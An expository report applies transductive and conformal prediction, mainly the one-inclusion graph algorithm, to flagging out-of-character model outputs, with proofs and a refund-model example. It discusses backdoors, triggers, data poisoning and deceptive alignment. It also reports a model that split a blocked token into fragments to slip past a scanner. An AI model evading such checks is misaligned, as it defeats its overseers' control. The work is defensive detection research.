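# Flagging out-of-character model outputs with transductive and conformal prediction

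## What it means for a single output to be out of character

Transductive prediction and conformal prediction are statistical methods that draw a conclusion about one new data point directly from a collection of earlier ones. Transductive prediction guesses the new point's answer, while conformal prediction measures how unusual the point is compared with the others. Both have guarantees that hold for a finite number of examples, provided the new point and the old ones come from the same random source. The methods were developed for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, but the same mathematics could be used to test whether a particular output from an AI model breaks the pattern in a record of the model's usual behavior.

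Suppose a company lets a language model decide refund requests. Of the first 999 requests, the model approved all 800 for less than $50 and refused all 199 for more. About thirty of the refused requests were for $350 to $450, and none was for more than $1,000. Request number 1,000 is for $400, and the model approves it. Does this decision fit the other 999? The 999 earlier pairs of request and reply are the reference examples, and n is their number. A detector uses the reference examples together with the new pair to decide whether to flag the new output as out of character.

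### From text to a label or a score

Refund replies are letters, and hardly any two match word for word, so a detector that compared raw text would treat nearly every output as new. It has to reduce each letter to something comparable, usually a label. The label is the part of the output being tested, most often a yes-or-no property such as whether the letter approves the refund. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) label each output 1 or 0 according to whether it shows a chosen behavior, such as giving working instructions for making chlorine gas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, describes the reduction in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* as reading a model one bit at a time, perhaps ignoring bits that do not matter, such as differences in phrasing.

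The choice of label determines what a detector can flag. If the model approves a $20 refund, as it always has, but insults the customer in the same letter, a detector that checks only the approval will miss the insult. Adding a second label, for insults, would allow the detector to catch it. *Conditional Anomaly Detection Using Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2011) used 749 labels for hospital records, each recording whether staff had ordered a particular lab test or given a particular drug within 24 hours. More labels also create more chances for false flags. If each of 749 tests flagged an ordinary case one time in a hundred, an ordinary patient would get seven or eight flags a day on average.

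A detector can also use a nonconformity score, a number that measures how much an input-output pair differs from the reference examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write it as s(x, y), with larger values for pairs that agree less with the earlier data. For refunds, the score could be the share of the ten reference requests closest in amount that got the opposite decision. The ten closest to $400 were all refused, so approval at that amount scores 1 and refusal scores 0. Valko and colleagues used a more elaborate version. They coded each label as +1 or −1, used the labels of similar past patients to compute a "soft" label in between, and took the distance between the soft label and the real one as the score.

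Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can approve a request once and refuse the same request the next time. Jones and colleagues sampled many outputs per query and found that many queries produce a given behavior with a small but non-zero probability, often below one in a hundred. "What the model usually does" is therefore a frequency. Much of the theory nevertheless treats a model as a fixed rule from inputs to labels. This is valid if the random seed counts as part of the input, but the rule then becomes much more complicated.

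### Wrong, unusual, or out of character

In this report, an output is "out of character" when it departs from what the model usually does on inputs of that kind. People easily confuse this with the output being wrong or the input being unusual, but these are separate complaints.

An output can be wrong and still be in character. If the law entitles customers to refunds on faulty goods at any price, the refund model has been making the same mistake since it began running, and its next refusal of a $200 claim will be wrong but in character. The $400 approval is out of character but may be correct, perhaps because the shop had charged the customer twice. Judging whether an output is in character requires only the reference examples, not the right answer, so any bad habits in those examples count as normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani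 (2026) make this dependence explicit. They use a small trusted set of examples to define normal behavior, and their detector looks for departures from it.

Erratic behavior and error are somewhat correlated. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports how well an AI agent's inconsistency across repeated runs of one task predicts that its majority answer is wrong. It uses AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best consistency measure reached 0.62 for Claude and between 0.69 and 0.78 for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini. These figures are much too low to treat an inconsistency flag as an error flag.

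Confusing an out-of-character output with an unusual input is a subtler mistake. A request for $9,000 would be unlike any in the record, but we would expect this model to refuse it. Approving the $400 request is odd, even though the amount and the decision are each common. Some thirty earlier requests were for similar amounts, and the model approves four requests in five, so a detector that looked at only the amounts or only the decisions would miss the odd combination. *MCODE* (2015) gives a similar example with pictures, in which an unusual image, such as one of a modern painting, has a label that is common across the database but wrong for that image. Valko and colleagues call the general task conditional anomaly detection, which means deciding whether a new label is unusual for its input, given n past pairs of inputs and labels.

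They also note that the task breaks down when a new input lies far from all past ones, because the past examples then support neither label and the detector has little basis for calling the actual one anomalous. Their method deliberately lowers its confidence on such isolated points. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give an example in which a conformal predictor compared a handwritten 6 with 7,291 known digits, once for each of the ten possible labels. Every label looked strange. The best, an incorrect "4", was at least as typical as only 1.43% of the examples, and the true label was at 0.38%. They suggest that the image itself may have been strange. A detector that tested only one label would have attributed the strangeness to that label. Testing the opposite label as well takes little extra work, and if both look strange, the input is more likely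 to be the cause.

Identical outputs can also come from different processes. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because it has picked up the features of an airplane or because someone has trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built a text version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one group of names ("Alice" and others like it) and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another ("Bob" and others). On some questions, the rule of thumb gives the right answer. One of their detectors, which read the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.81 on questions where the answers agree and 0.77 where they differ. Since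 the detector did no worse where the answers were the same, it must have used some signal other than the answer, and a test on labels has no access to such a signal.

### What the model might be doing instead

We can say that approval does not fit at $400 only if we assume something about the rules the model could be following. The assumed set of possible rules, each mapping inputs to labels, is the model's function class. A natural class for the refund model is the set of threshold rules, which refuse every request above some amount and approve the rest. A slightly richer class is the set of interval rules, which refuse every request between two amounts and approve the rest.

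The standard measure of how rich a class is, written d, is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines d in the usual way, as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A set of k inputs has 2^k possible labelings, and the class has to contain a rule for each one.

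For thresholds, d is at least 1 because a threshold at $20 refuses a $30 request and a threshold at $40 approves it, so both labelings of a single request occur. No threshold can refuse the smaller of two amounts and approve the larger, such as refusing $30 and approving $70, so d = 1. An interval of refused amounts can contain only $30, only $70, both, or neither, so d is at least 2 for intervals. But no interval can refuse $30 and $400 while approving $70, and the same problem arises with any three amounts, so d = 2.

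This small difference changes what the reference examples can establish. The record contains refusals on both sides of $400, so under either class, any rule that fits the record requires a refusal at $400, and the approval is a clear violation. At $9,000, a threshold that fits the record still requires a refusal, but an interval might end at $1,500, which would make approval consistent with everything the model has done. If the class contains every possible rule, the record doesn't determine the output at any new amount, including $400. ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, which runs to billions in large language models, so 999 reference examples are very few by comparison.

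### Comparable examples and two kinds of mistake

The reference examples and the tested pair must also be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Someone given the 1,000 refund decisions in a random order, without dates, could not tell which came last. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are slips drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. Exchangeability fails if the reference examples date from January and the tested request from the week after Christmas, or if a customer has tried fifty wordings to find one that gets an approval. It might also fail if the model behaves well during training and waits for an opportunity to do otherwise, a possibility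 known as deceptive alignment.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag on an ordinary output, and a miss is a failure to flag an out-of-character one. Power is the probability that the detector flags an out-of-character output, or one minus the probability of a miss. Neither error rate means much by itself. A detector that never raises a flag has no false alarms but also no power, and one that flags 1% of outputs at random has a false-alarm rate of only 1% but also a power of only 1%.

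### Answering for one point

The obvious way to test the $400 approval is induction, which means learning the model's general rule from the 999 examples and then applying it to the new case. Transduction goes directly from the examples to the new case. Vapnik, who brought the distinction into machine learning, argued against solving a general problem as a step toward solving a more specific one.

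The distinction between induction and transduction is not sharp because, as Gammerman and Vovk concede, a method that can predict the label of whatever point comes next implicitly defines a rule. The two differ mainly in their guarantees. An inductive guarantee typically has two parameters, one for how often the learned rule may err and one for the chance that learning yields a rule that good. A transductive guarantee has only the probability of an error on the point at hand, which is more convenient for someone who has to decide about a single output.

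Conformal prediction began as a transductive method. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) start from labeled examples of two classes and one unlabeled point. They make two versions of this data, called "pictures", which differ only in whether the new point is labeled 1 or −1. A support vector machine then fits a boundary between the two classes in each picture. The boundary depends on the support vectors, a usually small group of points that lie near it or on the wrong side of it. The new point must be a support vector in at least one picture. If it is one only when labeled −1, and the group is small, then the label −1 has made it one of the few points that are hard to classify, so the method predicts 1 with high confidence.

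The transductive method provides a confidence for each prediction, but it was less accurate than an ordinary support vector machine. On 100 handwritten digits, each a 2 or a 7, it made five mistakes and the ordinary machine made one. The inventors therefore suggested keeping the ordinary prediction and attaching the transductive confidence to it. The lower accuracy matters less for detection, because the model under test has already supplied a label. The detector only has to measure how poorly the new point fits the other examples under that label, and it can use the fit under the other label to check for strange inputs.

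### Testing at run time

Developers already test models before release, but those tests can miss rare behaviors, which is one reason to also test each output as it appears. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in an evaluation of 1,000, but will appear about 10,000 times in a billion. Some behaviors are also hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it showed failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, points out that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the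 full range of real use.

Inspecting the whole model more closely may not help either. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on all others. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor such that no feasible computation distinguishes the altered model from a clean one, even with full access to its internals. Because of this result, Christiano and colleagues chose to study detection at run time, when the defender can also use the particular input.

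Designers of a detector must also decide how much counts as one output. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, and the model split the token into two fragments and reassembled it while the program ran. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a detector that tests single actions could pass all of them. Testing whole sessions instead would require whole sessions as reference examples.

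Once the unit and the label are fixed, there are two ways to flag an output. The first, predict-and-compare, sets aside the model's label for the tested input, predicts that label from the reference examples, and flags the output if the two differ. For the $400 request, the prediction is "refuse" but the model approved, so the method flags the approval. Christiano and colleagues use this idea to defend against backdoors, with a predictor based on the one-inclusion graph, which represents the labelings that the function class allows. Predict-and-compare therefore requires a function class of limited complexity.

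Rank-by-strangeness gives a nonconformity score to all 1,000 pairs, including the tested one, and finds where the tested pair ranks. If the $400 approval has the highest score, with no ties, its conformal p-value (the share of scores at least as high as its own) is 1 in 1,000. The limit on false alarms then holds for any score that treats the pairs alike, even an uninformative one. But the method's power to detect out-of-character outputs depends almost entirely on the score. For example, a score that measured the length of the customer's surname would keep false alarms within the limit but would almost never catch the $400 approval.

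## Predicting one label from labeled examples

Predict-and-compare is only as reliable as its predictions, so it needs a predictor with a proven bound on its error rate. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) gave one in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* that works for any function class with a finite VC dimension d. They proved, mostly by counting, that given n reference examples, their one-inclusion graph algorithm mispredicts the label of a new input with probability at most d/(n + 1).

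It assumes that the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable and that a single rule in the function class fits every label, a condition called realizability in learning theory.

### The algorithm

In a small example record, the refund model approved requests for $20 and $40 and refused one for $80. The new request is for $60, and the function class is the set of threshold rules. The algorithm has four steps.

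1. List every way in which some rule in the class could label all n + 1 inputs, ignoring the known labels for now. A threshold rule can approve all four amounts, the cheapest three, the cheapest two, only the cheapest, or none, so there are five labelings.
2. Draw a graph with one vertex for each labeling, and join two labelings with an edge if they differ on exactly one input. Here the graph is a chain of five vertices and four edges.
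3. Give every edge a direction, keeping the largest number of outgoing edges at any vertex as small as possible. The directions may depend on which inputs are present, but not on their order or on the known labels.
4. Now use the known labels. If only one labeling agrees with all n of them, predict the label it assigns to the new input. Otherwise exactly two labelings agree with them. These differ only on the new input, so an edge joins them, and the prediction comes from the labeling that the edge points to.

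"Approve the cheapest three" and "approve the cheapest two" both fit the record, so the direction of the edge between them determines the prediction for the $60 request.

Each new input produces a new graph, and the predictions for different inputs may not all match any single rule in the class. For rich classes, the list of labelings can also be far too long to write out.

### Why the error is at most d/(n + 1)

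The n + 1 inputs with their true labels make up one vertex of the graph, the true vertex. When one label is hidden, the algorithm predicts it from the others. If no edge at the true vertex corresponds to the hidden input, only one labeling fits the remaining labels, and the prediction is right. If there is such an edge, the algorithm predicts the label at the vertex the edge points to, so it is wrong only when the edge points away from the true vertex. If each label is hidden in turn, the number of mistakes therefore equals the true vertex's out-degree, which is the number of edges pointing away from it.

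Because the inputs are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 was equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a mistake is the average out-degree of the true vertex divided by n + 1. The remaining step is to direct the edges so that every vertex has an out-degree of at most d.

This is possible if the graph does not have too many edges. The claim is that any set of labelings with VC dimension at most d has at most d times as many edges as vertices. One proof uses shifting, a technique from combinatorics that Haussler brought into learning theory, as Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein (2008), in *Shifting*, recount. Write the two labels as 0 and 1. Pick an input, and in each labeling that gives it a 1, change the 1 to a 0 unless the resulting labeling is already in the set. The number of labelings stays the same, and two other facts make the shift useful:

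- The number of edges does not fall. If two labelings differ on the chosen input alone, neither moves. For an edge that belongs to some other input, consider two patterns that differ only there. Each pattern may occur with a 0 at the chosen input, with a 1, or with both. Before the shift, one pattern might occur only with a 0 and the other only with a 1, which gives no edge. The shift moves both to 0, where they are neighbors.
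- The VC dimension does not rise. Suppose the shifted set shows every pattern on some group of inputs that includes the chosen one. Any labeling that still has a 1 at the chosen input stayed put because its 0 version was already there, so the original set showed every pattern too. If the group leaves out the chosen input, the shift changes nothing on it.

We repeat this for all the inputs until no labeling changes. Changing any 1 to a 0 in any labeling now gives another labeling in the set. If a labeling has k ones, the set therefore contains all 2^k variants of it on those k inputs, so k is at most d. Every edge joins a labeling to one with one fewer 1. If we assign each edge to the labeling with more ones, each labeling gets at most d edges. The final graph therefore has at most d times as many edges as vertices, and so did the original, since shifting never reduced the number of edges.

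The directions can be chosen by giving each vertex d slots and assigning every edge its own slot at one of its two ends. Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that this is possible if every collection of edges has at least as many slots at its endpoints as it has edges. This condition holds because the vertices touched by any collection also form a set with VC dimension at most d. Each edge then points away from the vertex that holds it, so no vertex has more than d outgoing edges. Haussler and colleagues find the assignment by solving a network flow problem.

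### Thresholds and intervals by hand

Thresholds need none of this machinery. Given 99 reference examples and a new request, all for different amounts, a threshold rule approves the k smallest of the 100 amounts and refuses the rest. Since k can be any whole number from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible labelings. Only neighboring values of k give labelings that differ on a single amount, so the graph is a path with 100 edges. If every edge points toward the labeling with more approvals, each vertex has one outgoing edge except the last, which has none, so the error is at most 1 in 100.

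With these directions, the algorithm predicts approval whenever the other labels allow either answer. Suppose the true rule approves the 80 cheapest requests. If the 80th or 81st label is hidden, the other labels allow either answer, so the algorithm predicts approval, which is correct for the 80th and wrong for the 81st. In every other case the neighboring labels determine the hidden one, so the algorithm makes one mistake in 100. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that picking the directions partly at random can lower the bound, here to 1 in 101.

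For intervals, where d = 2, approving when in doubt also works. A labeling refuses one unbroken run of amounts, and only the two ends of the run can cause a mistake. With the full record of 999 requests, the error is at most 2 in 1,000. But interval rules that fit the record can either approve or refuse the $9,000 request, and the algorithm predicts approval only because of how the edges point. The guarantee covers requests like those in the record, and such amounts are rare among them, so it gives no particular assurance about this one.

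A learner that chooses any rule in the class that fits the record has a weaker general guarantee. For thresholds and 99 examples, Rubinstein and colleagues' bound on its error rate is about 40%. This is very loose, because a threshold that fits the record can err only on the two amounts next to the boundary, or 2 in 100. For some richer classes, though, no learner restricted to rules from the class can match the best possible error rate.

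### How low the error can go

The edge count also gives a lower limit on the largest out-degree. Every edge is outgoing at exactly one end, so the average out-degree is the number of edges divided by the number of vertices, however the edges point. Some labeling must have an out-degree at least that high.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and the class contains every rule that refuses at most two of them. Its VC dimension is 2, and the graph has 500,501 vertices and 1,000,000 edges, or 1.998 edges per vertex. If someone shuffles all 1,000 inputs and hides the last one's label, every prediction method has some rule on which it errs with probability at least 1.998 in 1,000. The guarantee is 2 in 1,000, so no method can guarantee a much lower error probability.

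Independent draws can repeat an input, which makes the analysis harder, but the conclusion is similar. Li, Long and Srinivasan proved in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* that no algorithm can have a bound in terms of n and d that improves on the one-inclusion graph algorithm's by more than a factor of 1 + o(1), which approaches 1.

Realizability, meaning that some rule in the class fits all the labels, matters much more than these small differences. Without it, a learner can at best do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) puts the achievable gap between the learner's error rate and that rule's at order √(d/n). For d = 2 and 999 examples, that is about 4.5% before constants, on top of the best rule's own errors, compared with 0.2% in the realizable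 case. A language model that sometimes answers the same request differently is closer to the unrealizable case.

### An average over records

The bound d/(n + 1) applies to the predictor's error rate averaged over both the reference examples and the new input. The error rate with one company's record could be much higher than average if such records are rare enough.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. The predictor's error rate on new inputs is therefore at most d/((n + 1)δ) for all but a fraction δ of records. With thresholds and 99 examples, the average error rate is at most 1%, so the error rate is at most 20% for at least 95% of records.

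That guarantee is poor, and far too pessimistic for thresholds. The rule "approve when in doubt" errs only on amounts between the true threshold and the smallest refused amount in the record. This range covers more than 3% of all requests only if none of the 99 examples falls in the 3% of requests just above the threshold, which has probability 0.97^99, or about 5%. So for 95% of records, the rule's error is at most about 3%.

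In 2004 Warmuth conjectured that something similar holds for every class and for any directions that keep the out-degrees low, so the error would be of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, the best possible. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) disproved this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. For almost every class of practical interest, they constructed directions that keep the out-degrees within a constant factor of the usual limit, but whose high-probability error is no better than Markov's inequality implies.

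Their construction concentrates the permitted mistakes on a few unlucky records. The inputs are numbered 1 to 1,998 and are equally likely, and the class contains the rules that refuse at most one of them. The model being predicted refuses none. After a record of 999 different inputs, all approved, either label for a new input not in the record is consistent with the class. In the graph for any 1,000 inputs, the all-approve labeling has 1,000 edges, and one of them may wrongly point away from it without raising its out-degree above 1.

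Now call a record bad if the sum of its input numbers leaves a certain remainder when divided by 1,999. Leaving out different inputs from the same set of 1,000 gives different remainders, so each set contains at most one bad record. The algorithm can therefore predict refusal for every new input after a bad record and stay within the limit. With a suitable choice of remainder, at least one record in 1,999 is bad. After a bad record, the algorithm is wrong on all 999 unseen inputs, half of the total. If one record in 1,999 is bad, the average error is about 1 in 4,000, well below the guaranteed 1 in 1,000.

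The negative result applies to classes with arbitrarily large "star sets", in which one labeling has many neighbors that each differ from it on a different input. Intervals have them, because the interval of refused amounts can contain any one amount and none of the others. Thresholds have no large star sets, since no labeling on the path has more than two neighbors. Even for intervals, only some choices of direction fail. The closure algorithm, which for intervals predicts refusal only between the smallest and largest refused amounts, achieves the best possible high-probability bound, as Aden-Ali and colleagues note.

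### Repairing the guarantee by voting

When good directions are hard to identify, a learner can combine several predictors. Haussler and colleagues had already split the examples into about log(1/δ) parts, run the algorithm on each, and picked the best result. The error is then of order (d/n) × log(1/δ), while the best possible bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. For d = 100 and δ = 1/1,000, ignoring constants, these are 691/n and 107/n.

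A majority vote does better because it is wrong only where most of the predictors are wrong. Suppose three predictors each learn from a separate record of 333 examples, taken from a total of 999. In the construction above, scaled down to 333 examples, about one record in 667 is bad. Each predictor has fewer examples to learn from, but the majority fails only if at least two of the three records are bad, which happens about once in 150,000 times.

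Hanneke built on work by Simon to reach the best possible bound in 2016, using a vote among many rules that each fit a carefully chosen part of the data. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) shows that suitable votes among copies of the one-inclusion algorithm, run on different portions of the examples, are also optimal.

Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, studied a much simpler vote, which divides the examples into thirds, picks for each third any rule in the class that fits it, and takes the majority of the three predictions. The average error is of order d/n, which a single rule chosen this way cannot achieve in general. They also proved a nearly optimal high-probability bound and conjectured that the method is fully optimal. The method needs no graph, since an ordinary learner can produce each rule, but the one-inclusion algorithm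 has a sharper constant in its average error.

### Transductive and PAC guarantees

These high-probability bounds are the two-parameter guarantees of inductive learning, and the standard theory of them is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A predictor is approximately correct if its error is within the limit, and δ is the chance that the record yields a predictor whose error exceeds it.

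In the transductive setting, an adversary may choose all n + 1 inputs and the rule, and only the choice of which label to hide is random. A bound that holds in this setting also holds on average for independent draws from any single distribution, because such draws are exchangeable. Turning this average bound into a PAC guarantee requires either Markov's inequality, which gives a loose bound, or a vote among several predictors.

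A statistical learner can also be converted into a transductive one if its average error after n independent draws is at most ε, whatever the source. Given n + 1 fixed inputs with one label hidden, draw n times with replacement from the labeled ones, train the learner on these draws, and predict the hidden label. The draws have the same distribution as n draws from all n + 1 inputs that happen to miss the hidden one. The chance that n draws from all n + 1 inputs miss a given input is at least 1/e, or about 37%, so the transductive error is at most e × ε, less than three times the original bound. This argument fails when the learner's guarantee covers only some sources, and Bergam and colleagues caution that a statistical learner doesn't always convert into a transductive one.

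The choice between the two guarantees depends on how a company uses its record. If it draws a fresh record for each output it tests, the average error is what matters. If it collects 999 examples once and tests a million outputs against them, an unlucky record would raise the error rate across all million tests, so the PAC guarantee is the better choice.

### More than two labels

A refund model might also pass some requests to a human, which gives three labels instead of two. The one-inclusion algorithm still works, but labelings that differ on only one input can now come in groups of three. Rubinstein and colleagues join each group with a hyperedge, an edge that can have more than two ends. Directing a hyperedge means choosing one of its labelings as the prediction, and the hyperedge then counts as outgoing for the others.

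The VC dimension is defined only for two labels, so with more labels the error bound needs another measure of capacity. If the labels have a natural order, the pseudo-dimension is one candidate. It is the largest number of inputs for which, with some choice of a cut-off for each input, the class can produce every pattern of labels above and below the cut-offs. Suppose the model approves small requests, passes medium ones to a human, and refuses large ones. Three labels allow only two cut-offs, so any three inputs include two with the same cut-off. The smaller of these two requests can't get a label above the cut-off while the larger gets one below it, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 2. It is exactly 2, because two requests can get all four patterns if the smaller one has the lower cut-off.

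Rubinstein and colleagues stated an error bound equal to the pseudo-dimension divided by n + 1, which would be 2 in 1,000 here. *One-inclusion Hypergraph Density Revisited* (Simon and Szörényi, 2009) replaced a faulty proof of the underlying limit on edges with a sound one, and proved that the graph dimension can replace the pseudo-dimension. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that can be assigned target labels so that the class can produce every pattern of hits and misses. It doesn't require the labels to be ordered.

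Both dimensions only approximate the density of the hypergraph, which is the quantity that matters. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* gives a high-probability bound in terms of this density and proves that the bound is optimal. When there are infinitely many possible labels, as when the label is a whole text, picking any rule that fits the record can fail even though learning is possible. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues proved in 2022 that learning is possible exactly when the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of inputs that have a finite set of labelings where, for each labeling and each input, another labeling in the set differs only on that input.

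### Low error for every kind of input

A predictor with a low overall error can still have a high error on one kind of input. If 10 of 1,000 requests concern damaged goods, an overall error of 2 in 1,000 could mean that the predictor got two of those 10 wrong. A company might therefore want one predictor to have a low error on each of several kinds of request, such as those about damaged goods, those from new customers, and those made at weekends.

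Bergam and colleagues studied learners that have to serve several groups of inputs in the transductive setting. For each group, they took the lowest error a learner could achieve if only mistakes on that group counted. They then asked by what factor a single learner's error must exceed that minimum on at least one group.

If the groups do not overlap, the factor is exactly 1. Each edge of the graph belongs to the input on which its two labelings differ, so it belongs to at most one group. The learner can therefore choose the edge directions for each group separately.

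Overlapping groups can conflict. One of the constructions has four groups and six inputs, one for each pair of groups, so each group has three inputs. Each labeling has three neighbors, and the three inputs on which they differ from it form one group, its home group. A learner that only has to do well on one group can point all of that group's edges toward the labelings that have it as their home. It then makes at most one mistake on the group, whichever labeling is true. But every edge joins labelings with different home groups, and those two groups need opposite directions. Each labeling has three edges, each shared with another labeling, so there are 1.5 edges per labeling. Even if the learner picks directions at random, some labeling therefore has an average out-degree of at least 1.5, and when that labeling is true, the learner makes that many mistakes on average, all on its home group.

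With k groups, the same construction multiplies the error by at least (k − 1)/2. It needs an input for every pair of groups, so 1,000 inputs allow 45 groups and a factor of 22. An error of 1 in 1,000 on each group alone becomes at least 22 in 1,000 on some group. The factor grows linearly with the number of groups until that number reaches roughly the square root of n. Bergam and colleagues also give methods that keep the factor below the number of groups, or below about twice the square root of n, so it cannot grow much faster than in their construction.

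The penalty looks large partly because the benchmark is demanding. In the example with 45 groups, each group has 44 inputs, and the class can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension within a group is therefore 44, which would only guarantee an error rate of at most 44 in 1,000. A learner can reduce that to 1 in 1,000 on a single group only because it is also given all the labels outside the group.

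Error bounds are tighter when the examples are drawn independently from one source. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, showed that the error on any group chosen before the examples are drawn exceeds the usual bound, based on the VC dimension within that group, by at most a factor of order log n. Bergam and colleagues proved that if an adversary can choose the group after seeing the examples, the unavoidable factor is between order log n and order log² n. Neither factor depends on the number of groups.

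A company can avoid the penalty by sorting requests into groups that do not overlap, such as ranges of amounts. Small groups still have weaker guarantees, because the error within a group depends on how many examples it contains. If about 30 of 1,000 requests are for $350 to $450, and d = 1 within that range, the bound for a request of that size is about 1 in 30.

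## Turning the prediction into a flag

The error bound of the one-inclusion algorithm also limits the false-alarm rate of a predict-and-compare detector. If the bound's assumptions hold for the reference examples and the tested output together, the model's own label is the correct answer, so the detector raises a flag exactly when the algorithm mispredicts. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most d/(n + 1). For the refund model and its 999 examples, this limit is 1 in 1,000 with threshold rules and 2 in 1,000 with interval rules.

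The same bound can limit missed changes. Suppose the company collected its 999 examples from the original model, before anyone could tamper with it, and an attacker later changes the model's label on one randomly drawn input. The predictor uses only examples of the original model's behavior, so it predicts the original label with probability at least 1 − d/(n + 1). When it does, the altered label differs from the prediction and the detector raises a flag.

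Often there is no trusted record. A company that buys a finished model can collect examples only from the model it received, which may already contain a backdoor.

### When the examples come from the suspect model

If one model produced both the reference examples and the tested output, and its rule belongs to the class, then that rule fits all n + 1 pairs. Even a flagged output is therefore consistent with the reference examples. A flag arises only when a second rule in the class agrees with the model on every reference example but differs on the tested input, and the edge between the two labelings points toward the second rule's labeling.

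The flag on the $400 approval is different. That approval contradicts the record under both threshold and interval rules, so one of the assumptions must be false. Either the model changed after the company collected the record, it picks its answers partly at random, or its rule was never in the assumed class.

A simple class shows how a flag can arise without any contradiction. Label 1 means that the reply insults the customer, and the class contains every rule that produces an insult on at most one request. The class has VC dimension 1, because a single request can get either label but no rule gives label 1 to two requests.

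Suppose the record has 999 different requests and no insults, and the tested request is new. The 1,000 requests have 1,001 possible labelings, one without insults and 1,000 with a single insult each. The graph is a star with the insult-free labeling at the center, and each of the others differs from it on one request. If every edge points to the center, each outer labeling has one outgoing edge and the center has none, which is within the limit of d = 1. The algorithm then predicts a polite reply, and the detector flags an insult.

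That insult is consistent with the record, since the rule "insult only on this request" is in the class and fits all 1,000 pairs. The detector flags the output because the rule "never insult" fits the 999 examples equally well but predicts no insult on this request.

Such flags are rare when requests are drawn at random. If the exceptional request makes up a share q of all requests, a false alarm occurs only when that request is absent from the record and is then drawn next, which has probability q(1 − q)^999. This probability peaks at about 1 in 2,700, when q is 1 in 1,000. A more common exception would probably already be in the record, and the detector would then treat the insult as the model's usual reply to that request.

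A one-in-a-million exception would almost never come up by chance, but someone who knows the trigger can send it at any time. There is a 99.9% probability that the record lacks that request, and if it does, the detector flags the insult. The cap of d/(n + 1) applies only to randomly drawn inputs, so the detector can still catch an input that someone sends on purpose.

### Contaminated examples

An altered model may differ from the original on inputs other than the trigger. The disagreement rate, ε, is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the two may differ. If any of these inputs get into the record, they contaminate it with the altered model's labels. With ε = 0.0001, a record of 999 examples has up to a 10% chance of containing at least one contaminated example, and a record of 10,000 has up to a 63% chance.

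A larger record is therefore not always better. Suppose the original model never insults anyone, while the altered one insults every customer whose message contains a certain phrase. If the phrase occurs in one message in 10,000, a record of a million messages would contain about 100 insults. A good predictor trained on that record would learn the pattern and predict an insult the next time the phrase appears, so the detector would not flag the insult. A record of a few hundred messages would probably contain no insults, so a predictor trained on it would predict a polite reply and the detector would flag the insult. However, the general error bound for that predictor is much weaker.

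The remedy is to train many predictors on small batches and combine their predictions by vote. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this method under harsher conditions, where an adversary sees both the record and the tested input and may replace up to a share η of the examples with anything. The learner does not know which input the adversary is targeting. The paper proves that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

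Their algorithm splits the record into about 7ηn batches of at least 1/(7η) examples each, runs the one-inclusion algorithm on every batch, and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 100,000 examples and the adversary can replace 10 of them, so η = 0.0001. This gives 70 batches of about 1,429 examples, and the adversary can spoil at most 10 batches, or one in seven.

Without tampering, each predictor for interval rules, where d = 2, would err with probability at most about 0.14%. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of the predictors would err is at most six times that, or about 0.84%. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth would err without tampering, and tampering changes at most a seventh, so the correct label wins the vote easily. In general, the factors of 7 and 6 multiply to give an error of at most 42dη.

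Larger batches make each predictor more accurate but leave fewer of them. With only 19 batches, the same ten replaced examples could decide the vote.

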